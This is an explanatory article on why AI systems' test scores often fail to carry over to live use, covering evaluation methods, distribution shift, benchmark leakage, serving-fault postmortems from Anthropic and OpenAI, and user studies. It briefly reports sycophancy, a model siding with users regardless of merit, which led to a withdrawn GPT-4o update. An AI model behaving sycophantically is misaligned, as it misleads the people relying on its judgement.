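# Testing AI systems in production: whether performance in development carries over to live use

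## What does testing an AI system in production mean?

Testing an AI system in production means measuring how well it does its job while it serves real users. Software engineers use "production" for the setting in which real people write to the system, it reads live data, and its actions take effect in other software. Production follows development, in which a team builds the system and tries it on examples it has collected or made up. Most AI products go through development tests first because these are inexpensive and repeatable, and no customer suffers when the system fails one. However, the results may not fully hold once the system goes live.

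A system moves from development into production before it is fully rolled out. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". A pilot with one customer in a hundred would qualify. They call tests before deployment valuable, but add that most take place in controlled settings, without the variety of real use.

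Ordinary software goes through the same two stages, but with language models, test results are a less reliable guide to live performance. A conventional program that returns the right answer in testing will normally return it again for the same request, whereas a language model may word its answer differently or get it wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example involving agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

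### The model and the system around it

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot look up an order or refund anybody. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes what the financial company Nubank built around a model so that it could help customers whose new bank card had not arrived. The engineers wrote instructions, turned the handbook for human staff into step-by-step routines, and added reply templates and a scratchpad for facts gathered during the conversation. They also gave the model three tools, to look up the customer, check the card's tracking status and order a replacement. The resulting agent passes the conversation to a person if it cannot fetch the data it needs or has low confidence in its reply.

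Customers use all of these parts together, and changing one can disrupt another. When the Nubank engineers replaced OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the new model did not look up the customer's data before replying, because its instructions didn't include that step. GPT-4.1 had inferred it. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then did better with customers than the GPT-4.1 one.

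Changing the instructions while keeping the model fixed can move a score just as much. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) had a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. It passed 26 of 30 cases, but only 9 after Commey added some general-purpose rules to the end of the prompt. Thirty cases on one small model are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they show that the score measured the model and prompt together.

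A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually used to compare models. A fair comparison holds everything else constant, so benchmarks mostly leave out a model's surroundings in production, such as one company's refund tool or customer records. According to *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), the tester typically puts each question separately to a model with no memory of any earlier conversation.

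Benchmarks for agents supply their own tools, and sometimes a second model that plays the customer, instead of the tools and customers the agent would have in production. Anthropic's engineers point out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates "the harness and the model working together", where the harness is the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. Their model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, then 95% after they corrected faulty grading and moved it to a less restrictive harness. Because they made both changes before the second score, the two scores don't show how much the harness contributed. They advise testing an agent that works roughly as the production agent does.

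Even small simplifications in test data can hide a failure. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a model meant to judge whether a suspicious string in a programmer's code was a real password or key. Sometimes the model instead assessed a neighbouring string with a more secret-looking name, and gave a plausible explanation for that string. A test with only one candidate string per example would easily miss this error. GitHub's engineers caught it because they had kept the clutter of real code in their test data.

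### Names for the tests

Offline evaluation means scoring a system on a fixed or simulated set of tasks, without live users. Online evaluation means measuring it on live traffic, through experiments or monitoring. The terms don't refer to an internet connection, so a test that sends a thousand stored questions to a model over the internet is still offline.

Field evaluation lies between the two. The tester chooses the questions, but puts them to the system through real users' own accounts and interfaces. Wang and colleagues, who draw this distinction, recruited 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to log in, paste in set questions and copy back the answers. Whatever the product had stored about each user could then affect the reply. (They use "offline" in a narrower sense than most engineers, for questions put to a model that has no memory of the user.)

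A person or a program has to grade the system's answers. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another system's outputs, usually against written criteria. It is fast and cheap but makes mistakes. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues tuned the instructions of four such judges and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three human analysts. On examples held back from the tuning, the judges matched the analysts' majority verdict between 73% and 89% of the time. GitHub's engineers check a judge's verdicts as they would any other prediction.

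A live outcome is the result that matters in use, such as a support request resolved without a human. To find out whether a new version improves it, companies run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or the new version and compare outcomes. Random assignment helps companies avoid the common error of mistaking a correlation for an effect. For example, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, report that Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more crashes and are also less likely to cancel. In customer support, differences in human staffing between the groups can also distort a comparison, so in the A/B tests in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*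 (2026), the same pool of operators took over unresolved chats from both groups.

Before a full A/B test, teams often use two lower-risk methods, shadow tests and canary releases. A shadow test runs the new version on copies of live requests without showing users its answers. It can expose crashes and bad replies, but it cannot measure live outcomes because customers never see the replies and so cannot react to them. A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the new version and lets the team roll it back quickly. Nubank starts its new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic.

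### Level, ranking and change

An invented online shop, for example, uses an AI agent to answer messages about orders and refunds. In the offline test, the agent replies to 500 stored past requests, and an LLM judge given the shop's written policy marks each reply correct or incorrect. The live outcome is whether a request is resolved, meaning that the agent did not hand the customer over to a human and the customer did not contact the shop about the matter again within seven days.

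That live outcome also has faults. It counts a customer who gives up and never writes again as resolved, and a customer who reports a fraudulent order and is rightly passed to a human as a failure. For this reason, *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents in production, uses user satisfaction as the main live measure and handover as a secondary one, since "an appropriate handoff is a correct outcome". But Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise its agent's satisfaction score by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to humans, though the agent then resolves fewer requests automatically. Live outcomes are closer than test scores to what the shop wants, but they still measure it only indirectly.

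Suppose the shop tests agents from three suppliers offline, then runs each one live on a random third of its customers. All the figures are invented.

| Agent | Offline: replies correct under policy | Live: requests resolved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 61% |
| B | 86% | 57% |
| C | 79% | 44% |

The level of performance carries over if the live result matches the test score. Here the two differ by 29 to 35 points, and a manager who had cut the human support team because of the 92% score would be short of staff within a week. The ranking carries over if the system that scores better in testing is also better live, which is true here for every pair. A shop that only wanted to know which agent to buy would therefore have chosen correctly from the offline test.

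Part of the drop from development to live use would occur even if the agent's replies were just as good, because a correct reply doesn't always resolve the customer's request. The shop can measure this part by having the judge grade a sample of agent A's live replies, in line with Commey's recommendation to run the same checks on live traffic as in development. Suppose the judge finds 84% of them correct. Then eight of the 31 missing points come from worse replies to live requests than to stored ones. The other 23, which need a different fix, are the difference between the share of replies that are correct and the share of requests that are resolved.

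If level did carry over, ranking would mostly follow. For example, if every agent's live result were within two points of its test score, only agents whose test scores were less than four points apart could swap places. But ranking can carry over without level, as in the table, where the agents keep the same order but their test scores are useless for predicting the level of their live results.

The shop buys agent A, and its team starts improving it. The judge has been marking replies down for leaving out conditions of the refund policy, so the team tells the agent to list every condition that applies.

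| Agent A | Offline: correct under policy | Live: handed to a human | Live: no handover, but renewed contact within seven days | Live: resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 92% | 22% | 17% | 61% |
| After the change | 96% | 29% | 16% | 55% |

Carry-over of change means that a higher offline score brings better live performance. This change gains four points offline but loses six live. The judge may still have scored the replies correctly, because the new ones are more complete, but some customers ask for a human when they see a page of conditions.

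Comparing an old version with a new one is formally a case of ranking two systems. The edited agent A has the best test score, yet it has dropped behind agent B in live use. The distinction is still useful because the two decisions differ. Rival products differ in many ways, often by a wide margin, whereas an edit changes one thing a little, and its author frequently chose it because the judge would score it higher. A team that makes edits every week also needs to know how large their live effects are, such as whether a gain of four points offline becomes three points live, half a point, or nothing.

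### Where live testing came from

Web companies routinely ran live experiments years before they had chatbots built on large language models to test. In 2012 an employee of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, proposed a longer headline for advertisements. The idea went untested for more than six months because nobody thought it was promising. When a developer tried it on a random share of users, revenue rose by 12%, an increase worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, who tell this story, also report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. For heavily tuned products such as Bing and Google, the share on some measures was 10% to 20%.

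Those ideas had little behind them except somebody's judgement. For recommender systems, the programs that choose which film or news story to show next, researchers added an offline score. They hide the latest part of a user's history and check whether the algorithm would have recommended what the user went on to choose. The weakness of this method is that people can only click on what the old system showed them. Live tests take weeks, though, and *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, describes offline tests as the usual way to choose the few candidates to test live. It also says that researchers often find a "weak or missing correlation" between offline and live results, and lists this as an open challenge.

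Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) found in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* that recommending the most popular stories on the Swiss news site was the best strategy offline and the worst one live. In Amazon's product search, by contrast, offline measures picked the better of two ranking models up to 97% of the time, according to *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models*. *How Researchers Could Obtain Quick and Cheap User Feedback on their Algorithms* (2022) gives a reason to expect offline and live results to disagree, which applies almost unchanged to chatbots: offline tests evaluate an algorithm, while users experience the whole system it is part of.

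The answer can also depend on which live outcome you choose. *Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild* (Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of suggesting what to watch next on the Norwegian streaming service TV 2. The first relied heavily on what the viewer had just watched, while the second used only the viewer's general tastes. The first scored about forty times higher offline, but the second drew slightly more clicks live, 1.73% of recommendations shown against 1.65%. However, the service cared about viewing time, and viewers who clicked on the first method's suggestions were more likely to watch at least half of the film or episode, 26.7% against 24.2%.

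## Why can a system that did well in development do worse in live use?

In the invented shop, agent A's replies were correct 92% of the time on stored requests and 84% of the time on live ones. The live requests may be harder, the model may have learned something true only of the test data, the team may have tuned the agent to the test, the answer key may be faulty, or the servers may run the agent badly. Each cause needs a different fix, and the shop can't tell from the two scores alone which one it has.

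### Different inputs

A test score is an average over the mix of requests in the test set. Suppose an agent handles 95% of easy requests correctly and 60% of hard ones. If 10% of the test requests are hard, it scores 91.5% (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60). If 40% of live requests are hard, it gets only 81% right (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60), even though its accuracy on each kind is unchanged. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between test inputs and live inputs, and a changed mix is the simplest example.

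The mix of easy and hard requests can also reverse a ranking. A rival agent that gets 90% of easy requests and 75% of hard ones right would score 88.5% on that test set, three points behind, but 84% live, three points ahead. A team that knows its live mix can correct both errors without writing a new question, by scoring easy and hard requests separately and weighting them by their live shares. But the test set may have hardly any hard cases. GitHub's engineers warn that a cleaned-up dataset may leave out ambiguous cases, or include context that would be missing or cut short in production.

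Reweighting doesn't help if the test inputs contain a clue that live inputs lack. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis in the test photographs. A clinic using the model to help with diagnosis would show it lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

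For language models, the wording of a question can matter in a similar way. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini reword nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks five times each, without changing the answer options. Accuracy across 34 models declined significantly. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tried questions in the writing styles of many invented people and found lower average scores in nearly all cases. But *Position* (2025), which tested seven small open models on natural rephrasings, found that scores typically differed from the benchmark figure by 10 to 50 percentage points, some higher and some lower. Machine-made rewordings are tidier than what customers type, so these experiments are only a rough guide to the size of the live effect.

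### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues argue that mismatched data only partly explains why a system does worse in live use. Two models trained in the same way on the same examples often fail differently once they go live, which mismatched data alone would not explain.

The reason they give is underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples set aside at random from the same source as the training data. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one. Because the models do equally well on the test, which one the team gets depends on details that nobody thought important, such as the random numbers used to start training. The models may still behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

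D'Amour and colleagues checked this with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the final stage of training, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these photographs than on the standard test, and a statistical check suggested that the smaller number of photographs (287, against 3,712 in the standard test) did not explain the difference. Two of the copies were about equally good at predicting risks that matched the real rates of disease on all four familiar cameras, but they differed markedly on the new one.

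They found the same thing when they trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All the versions had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how closely each version's predictions about "he" and "she" followed the real share of women in each profession, in sentences whose wording already settled the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across versions, so accuracy gave almost no indication of how much a version stereotyped.

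### Scores fall more than rankings change

The best evidence on image classifiers shows that a test ranking remains useful when the data changes, so underspecification is not the whole explanation. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model names the object in a photograph. Although they collected new photographs from the same website and period, and gave the human labellers the original instructions, accuracy fell by 11% to 14%.

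The order of the models, however, hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points. A model that scored 80% on the old set would score about 69% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would score about 57%, so the better model slightly extends its lead. Most of the gains that a decade of research had made on the old set also carried over to the new one.

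Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 trained models on several kinds of changed data and found the same pattern in most cases. For satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation between models (after they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%). The pattern did not hold for images of breast tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data, where staining and imaging methods differed. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one.

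These results conflict less than they seem to. Even the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues printed as examples scored anywhere from 35% to 83%, and it is fairly easy to rank models that far apart. D'Amour and colleagues compared near-identical models whose test scores barely differed, so there was almost no ranking to preserve. Recht and colleagues' results show the same thing on a small scale. The top model on the old ImageNet set led the fourth-place model by 0.4 points, but on the new set it finished third and the fourth-place model came first. The hospital images are the exception, and nobody could have predicted that from the familiar hospitals' scores alone.

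Later work on language models fits this picture reasonably well. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings stayed fairly stable when they reworded the questions, but their models' average scores ranged from 24%, about what guessing would achieve, to 87%, which made the ranking easy to preserve. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that rewording largely preserved the order of 23 models on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU but changed it more on two other benchmarks. In the *MÖVE* (2026) benchmark for the German public sector, changing the prompt moved some models by up to seven places out of 15 on the overall score. The top and bottom groups stayed apart, and the movement came from mid-range models whose scores were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 could move a model several places. Larger shifts do occur. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* records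 models falling by as many as 19 places or rising by as many as 14 when the writing style changed, and *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites a finding that shuffling the answer options on MMLU can move a model by up to eight places.

Those experiments all kept the task the same, but *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) examined whether scores on one task predict results on others. It gave 23 open models four well-known tests of common sense, repaired versions of those tests, and eight other tasks that ought to need the same skill, such as recognising sarcasm or tracking what a character in a story wrongly believes. Three of the four repaired tests ranked the models much as the originals had. But once model size and general ability were taken into account, the common-sense scores consistently helped to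 predict results for unfamiliar model families on only a few of the eight tasks. Some of the tasks had as few as 31 examples, which would make any ranking less reliable. Still, repairing the test questions did not make the scores better predictors. A buyer can probably trust a clear lead on a test of the actual job, but a lead of a point or two, or any lead on a test of a related skill, is much weaker evidence.

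### Tuned and leaked test sets

A team that tries many versions on one test set and keeps the winner will usually end up with a score that is too high. Suppose twenty versions of an agent would each get 85% of all possible requests right. With 500 test requests, luck typically moves a score by about 1.6 points in either direction. If each version's luck were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 88% on average, then fall back to about 85% on fresh requests even though the agent hadn't got worse. In practice, all the versions are tested on the same 500 requests and tend to fail on the same ones, so the inflation is smaller.

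Test scores can also be inflated when test questions leak into the training data. Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, which can include published benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has memorized an answer can get the question right without being able to do the task.

ImageNet seemed especially likely to suffer from over-tuning, since researchers had been competing on the same images for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy on new images into the parts due to tuning on the old test set, real differences between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 new photographs, chance could account for only about one percentage point. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the changed images, they compared older models with newer ones. Newer models were developed after more tuning on the old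 test set, so if tuning caused the drop, their accuracy should fall the most.

Newer models lost less accuracy on the new images than older ones did. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that the researchers rebuilt in the same way, the best recent model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest photographs they had collected, scores returned almost exactly to their original ImageNet levels. Small choices about which photographs to keep had lowered scores by more than ten points, while years of tuning had done surprisingly little harm.

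We can't safely assume the same for language models. The ImageNet models learned from a separate set of training photographs, whereas it is hard to be sure what is in a large language model's training text. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, larger models tended to lose more accuracy when MMLU questions were reworded (a correlation of 0.84). Larger models can memorise more text, so they may have partly memorised the original wording, but you'd expect the same pattern if the small models were already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

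### Scores that stand in for the live outcome

Even when the inputs are realistic and the test is fresh, the answer key can reward the wrong thing. GitHub's engineers ran into this problem with their system for sorting real passwords and keys from false alarms. Developers dismiss alerts they judge to be false, but they also dismiss alerts because they have already replaced the password, accept the risk, or need to get on with work the alert is blocking. A model graded against those past decisions could earn a high score by hiding alerts about real passwords.

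GitHub's engineers therefore recommend checking important or ambiguous labels by hand. They also refused to combine everything into one score, because hiding a real password does more damage than showing a developer an unnecessary alert. They looked for the version that cut false alarms the most while still catching an acceptable share of real secrets. That version raised 95% fewer false alarms on the offline data, which they treated as a reason to start a live experiment, not as proof of how the system would behave in production.

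Anthropic misjudged a trade-off of this sort in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, explains that at the "high" effort setting, the model could think for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, "medium" effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so on March 4 Anthropic made it the default. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. On April 7 the company changed the default back, after learning that users preferred to choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

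The tests may have been accurate about the tasks in them, but they could not measure how much a programmer would mind a small loss of quality compared with a long wait. A crude live measure would have misled the company too. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, so anyone counting how many people switched might have concluded that users were content.

### Faults in the serving system

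The same model can give worse answers in live use than in testing because of the systems that serve it. These include servers that distribute traffic, several makes of chip, software that shortens long conversations, and tools that can fail or time out. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes in unusual detail three faults in these systems that overlapped for several weeks.

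The earliest fault began on August 5, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set those servers up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word). At first, only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. Then, on August 29, a routine change to traffic balancing unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-text servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Because the routing was "sticky", a user's follow-up messages would probably go to the same wrong server.

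On August 25 Anthropic introduced a second fault by misconfiguring some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The company reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining fault had a longer history. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random from the likely ones. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so many chips work together to find the most likely tokens. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some operations used more precise numbers than others, so they ranked different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the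 precision problem and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had been hiding a worse fault. A fast method for finding the top tokens could return completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and some batch sizes. A batch is a group of requests that the chips process together.

This fault was very hard to track down because its appearance could depend on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3. The company could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

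Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had its engineers try the models by hand, and released changes to a small canary group first. The company says its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and finishes the task, and that it relied too much on noisy tests. Suppose 0.8% of requests fail outright and the rest are normal. A system that usually scores 92% on 500 test requests would lose less than one point, but chance alone can easily move the score by two. If the test requests never pass through the faulty servers, the failures won't affect the score at all.

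User reports were more informative, but Anthropic struggled to interpret them. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine. Anthropic has since built tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the production servers.

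Anthropic missed problems again within months. The April 2026 postmortem describes two faults in Claude Code besides the change of effort setting. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour away. A bug made the program keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use all failed to catch this. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed.

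On April 16 the company added a prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. When engineers later removed prompt lines one by one and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on April 20. The developer Willison (2026) blamed users' complaints on the software around the models, not on the models. A better test set could have caught this fault before release, but not the fault in idle sessions.

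InfoQ (2026) reports that many Anthropic staff had been using different builds of Claude Code from the public one. It also describes an outside audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found Claude increasingly editing code before researching the problem. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but someone with enough of their own records could evidently see a change that the company had difficulty reproducing.

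OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its own coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports several small faults rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the company removed it. When a conversation grew too long for the model, Codex replaced it with a summary, and tests confirmed that results got worse with each repeated summary. In some sessions, the agent kept retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a token-selection bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team also ruled out several suspected causes, including web search and two extra blank lines in each request.

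That search missed another fault, which John Zachary Fitch, a Codex user, traced to a security change that OpenAI had released on October 1, 2025, a month before the team published its findings. Codex runs other programs on the user's computer, and the change removed settings that tell some of those programs where to find the software libraries they need. Those programs could then use the wrong library and run far more slowly, often without a clear error message. OpenAI's engineers had tested every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, which would include the affected release, 0.43, and saw no loss of performance. Their test machines probably didn't depend on the missing settings. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

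Providers still face incidents of this kind. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI told customers in a status notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), that it was investigating a possible problem with the model. It did not yet give a cause.

### What a better test set can fix

A better test set can largely remove the errors that come from the wrong mix of requests, from leaks and from repeated tuning. The team needs recent live requests, enough hard ones to score separately, and a private set of questions that it rarely uses. It can also correct bad labels, as GitHub's engineers did, though only live outcomes can show whether the corrected score tracks what users want. With underspecification, better tests help only with differences that the team thinks to test for. For example, a team that suspects a new camera will cause trouble can photograph some retinas with it.

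A test set that runs on a separate copy of the system will miss most serving faults. Sending the same questions through the production servers works better, and OpenAI found its weaker hardware partly by testing each type separately. Rare faults, and faults that appear only after an hour's idleness or on one user's unusual computer, will usually be found only in live use, as will the ways people react to the answers. For its Codex investigation, OpenAI rebuilt the command for reporting a bad result so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact machine that had served the conversation. They were soon sorting through more than a hundred reports a day.

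## What changes when real people use the system?

A model can do worse with people than it did on a test, even when the servers work perfectly. The product may add material, such as notes about the user, to a question before the model receives it. People may leave out facts that the model needs, or get a good answer and not use it.

### What the product adds to a question

ChatGPT stores facts about its users, and Gemini can draw on their search history. To find out how much this changes the answers, Wang and colleagues had 800 American volunteers, 400 on each product, ask 13 questions from their own accounts. There were equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The researchers also sent the questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, which lets programs call a model directly. Those calls included no information about any user.

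Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or credit cards. On all nine, the answers varied more between users' accounts than between API calls. When the question was about companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. This variation is reasonable, since people like different companies and the products are meant to adapt to them. But a tester who had used only the API would have badly misjudged what users were seeing.

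The other four questions came from benchmarks and had correct answers. Two were from MMLU's college medicine section and two from ETHICS, which asks whether an action is acceptable. On one MMLU question, the responses from users' accounts included all four answer options, some of which never appeared in the API responses. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which the models already gave inconsistent answers, so these four can't show how much a score on a whole benchmark would change.

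The researchers simulated users because running a whole benchmark through people's accounts would have cost too much. They ran 514 MMLU questions for ten simulated users at a time, giving the model either a stranger's past conversation or an invented profile before each question. Gemini scored lower for every simulated user than in any of the ordinary API runs. The spread in scores between simulated users was comparable to the 3.7 points separating first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. When GPT-4o mini was given past conversations, on 23% of the questions it gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs. The simulations may exaggerate the effect, because the invented profiles produced more varied answers to the recommendation questions than real accounts did.

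The study has other weaknesses. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, only half finished, and some of the others gave up because they did not want to log in to a chatbot. Both models were small and are now old. More importantly, a chat product differs from an API call in ways besides memory, such as the hidden instructions the provider adds, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from personalisation.

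Two of the same researchers, Ho and Koyejo, later took part in a study with personalisation switched off. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a program to send identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the chat website, within seconds of each other. They used new accounts with memory turned off and a fresh chat for every question. They also turned off web search and other tools, or in Gemini's case told the model not to search.

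All seven systems still scored lower in the chat product, by 3.4 points on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for one Gemini setting to 4.6 for GPT-5.4, about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The largest drop on a single test was 28 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The test gives a model someone's account of a personal conflict, then a version with the moral positions reversed, and checks whether the model sides with the writer both times.

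Rankings carried over only partly. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. As with the image classifiers and reworded questions, rankings carried over better when the systems' scores were further apart. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. Even a five-point lead did not always hold. On WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but finished slightly behind it in the chat product.

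The researchers could not reproduce the chat results by adjusting the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chat product's, but hardly changed the accuracy gap. Changing the amount of randomness or reasoning did not account for the gap either. The researchers could not confirm that each provider runs exactly the same model in the chat product and the API, so a difference in models may explain part of the gap.

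### What people leave out

Both of those studies supplied the questions word for word, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, let people write their own. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, such as a persistent headache. Each participant had to choose a level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

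The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The experiment found no benefit from giving the models to the public, although a hospital that relied on the models' own results would have expected a large one.

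Part of the loss came from the models mentioning a relevant condition less often. They did so about 69% of the time in conversation with people, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the whole scenario. To see why, the researchers read 30 conversations. In 16, the person's first message left out necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made it harder for the model to suggest anything else.

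The models were partly responsible too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would normally ask about missing symptoms, and a chatbot can do the same. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested one that was built to ask for context, and its 130 participants preferred it to the ordinary model it was based on. However, people can prefer a chatbot without making better decisions with it.

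Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured the same kind of loss on questions with a single right answer. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and morality from the MMLU benchmark and paid people to answer some alone and some with a chatbot, with a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right when tested alone but that people using it got wrong. The model failed to give the right answer in 64% of those conversations (a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%). Often the person had asked a related but different question, or had left out information that a maths problem needed.

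Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the person repeats the question almost exactly, gets an answer and submits it. The benchmark's format also mattered. When the researchers made a model reply with just the letter of an answer option, as many leaderboards do, its score differed from the accuracy of people using it by 21 points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when the model could answer in its own words.

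GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank when people used the models. It was 25 points when the models worked alone, nine when people went straight to the chatbot, and five when they tried each question themselves first. A company that chooses a cheaper model over an expensive one may therefore lose less accuracy than the benchmark suggests.

### What people do with the answer

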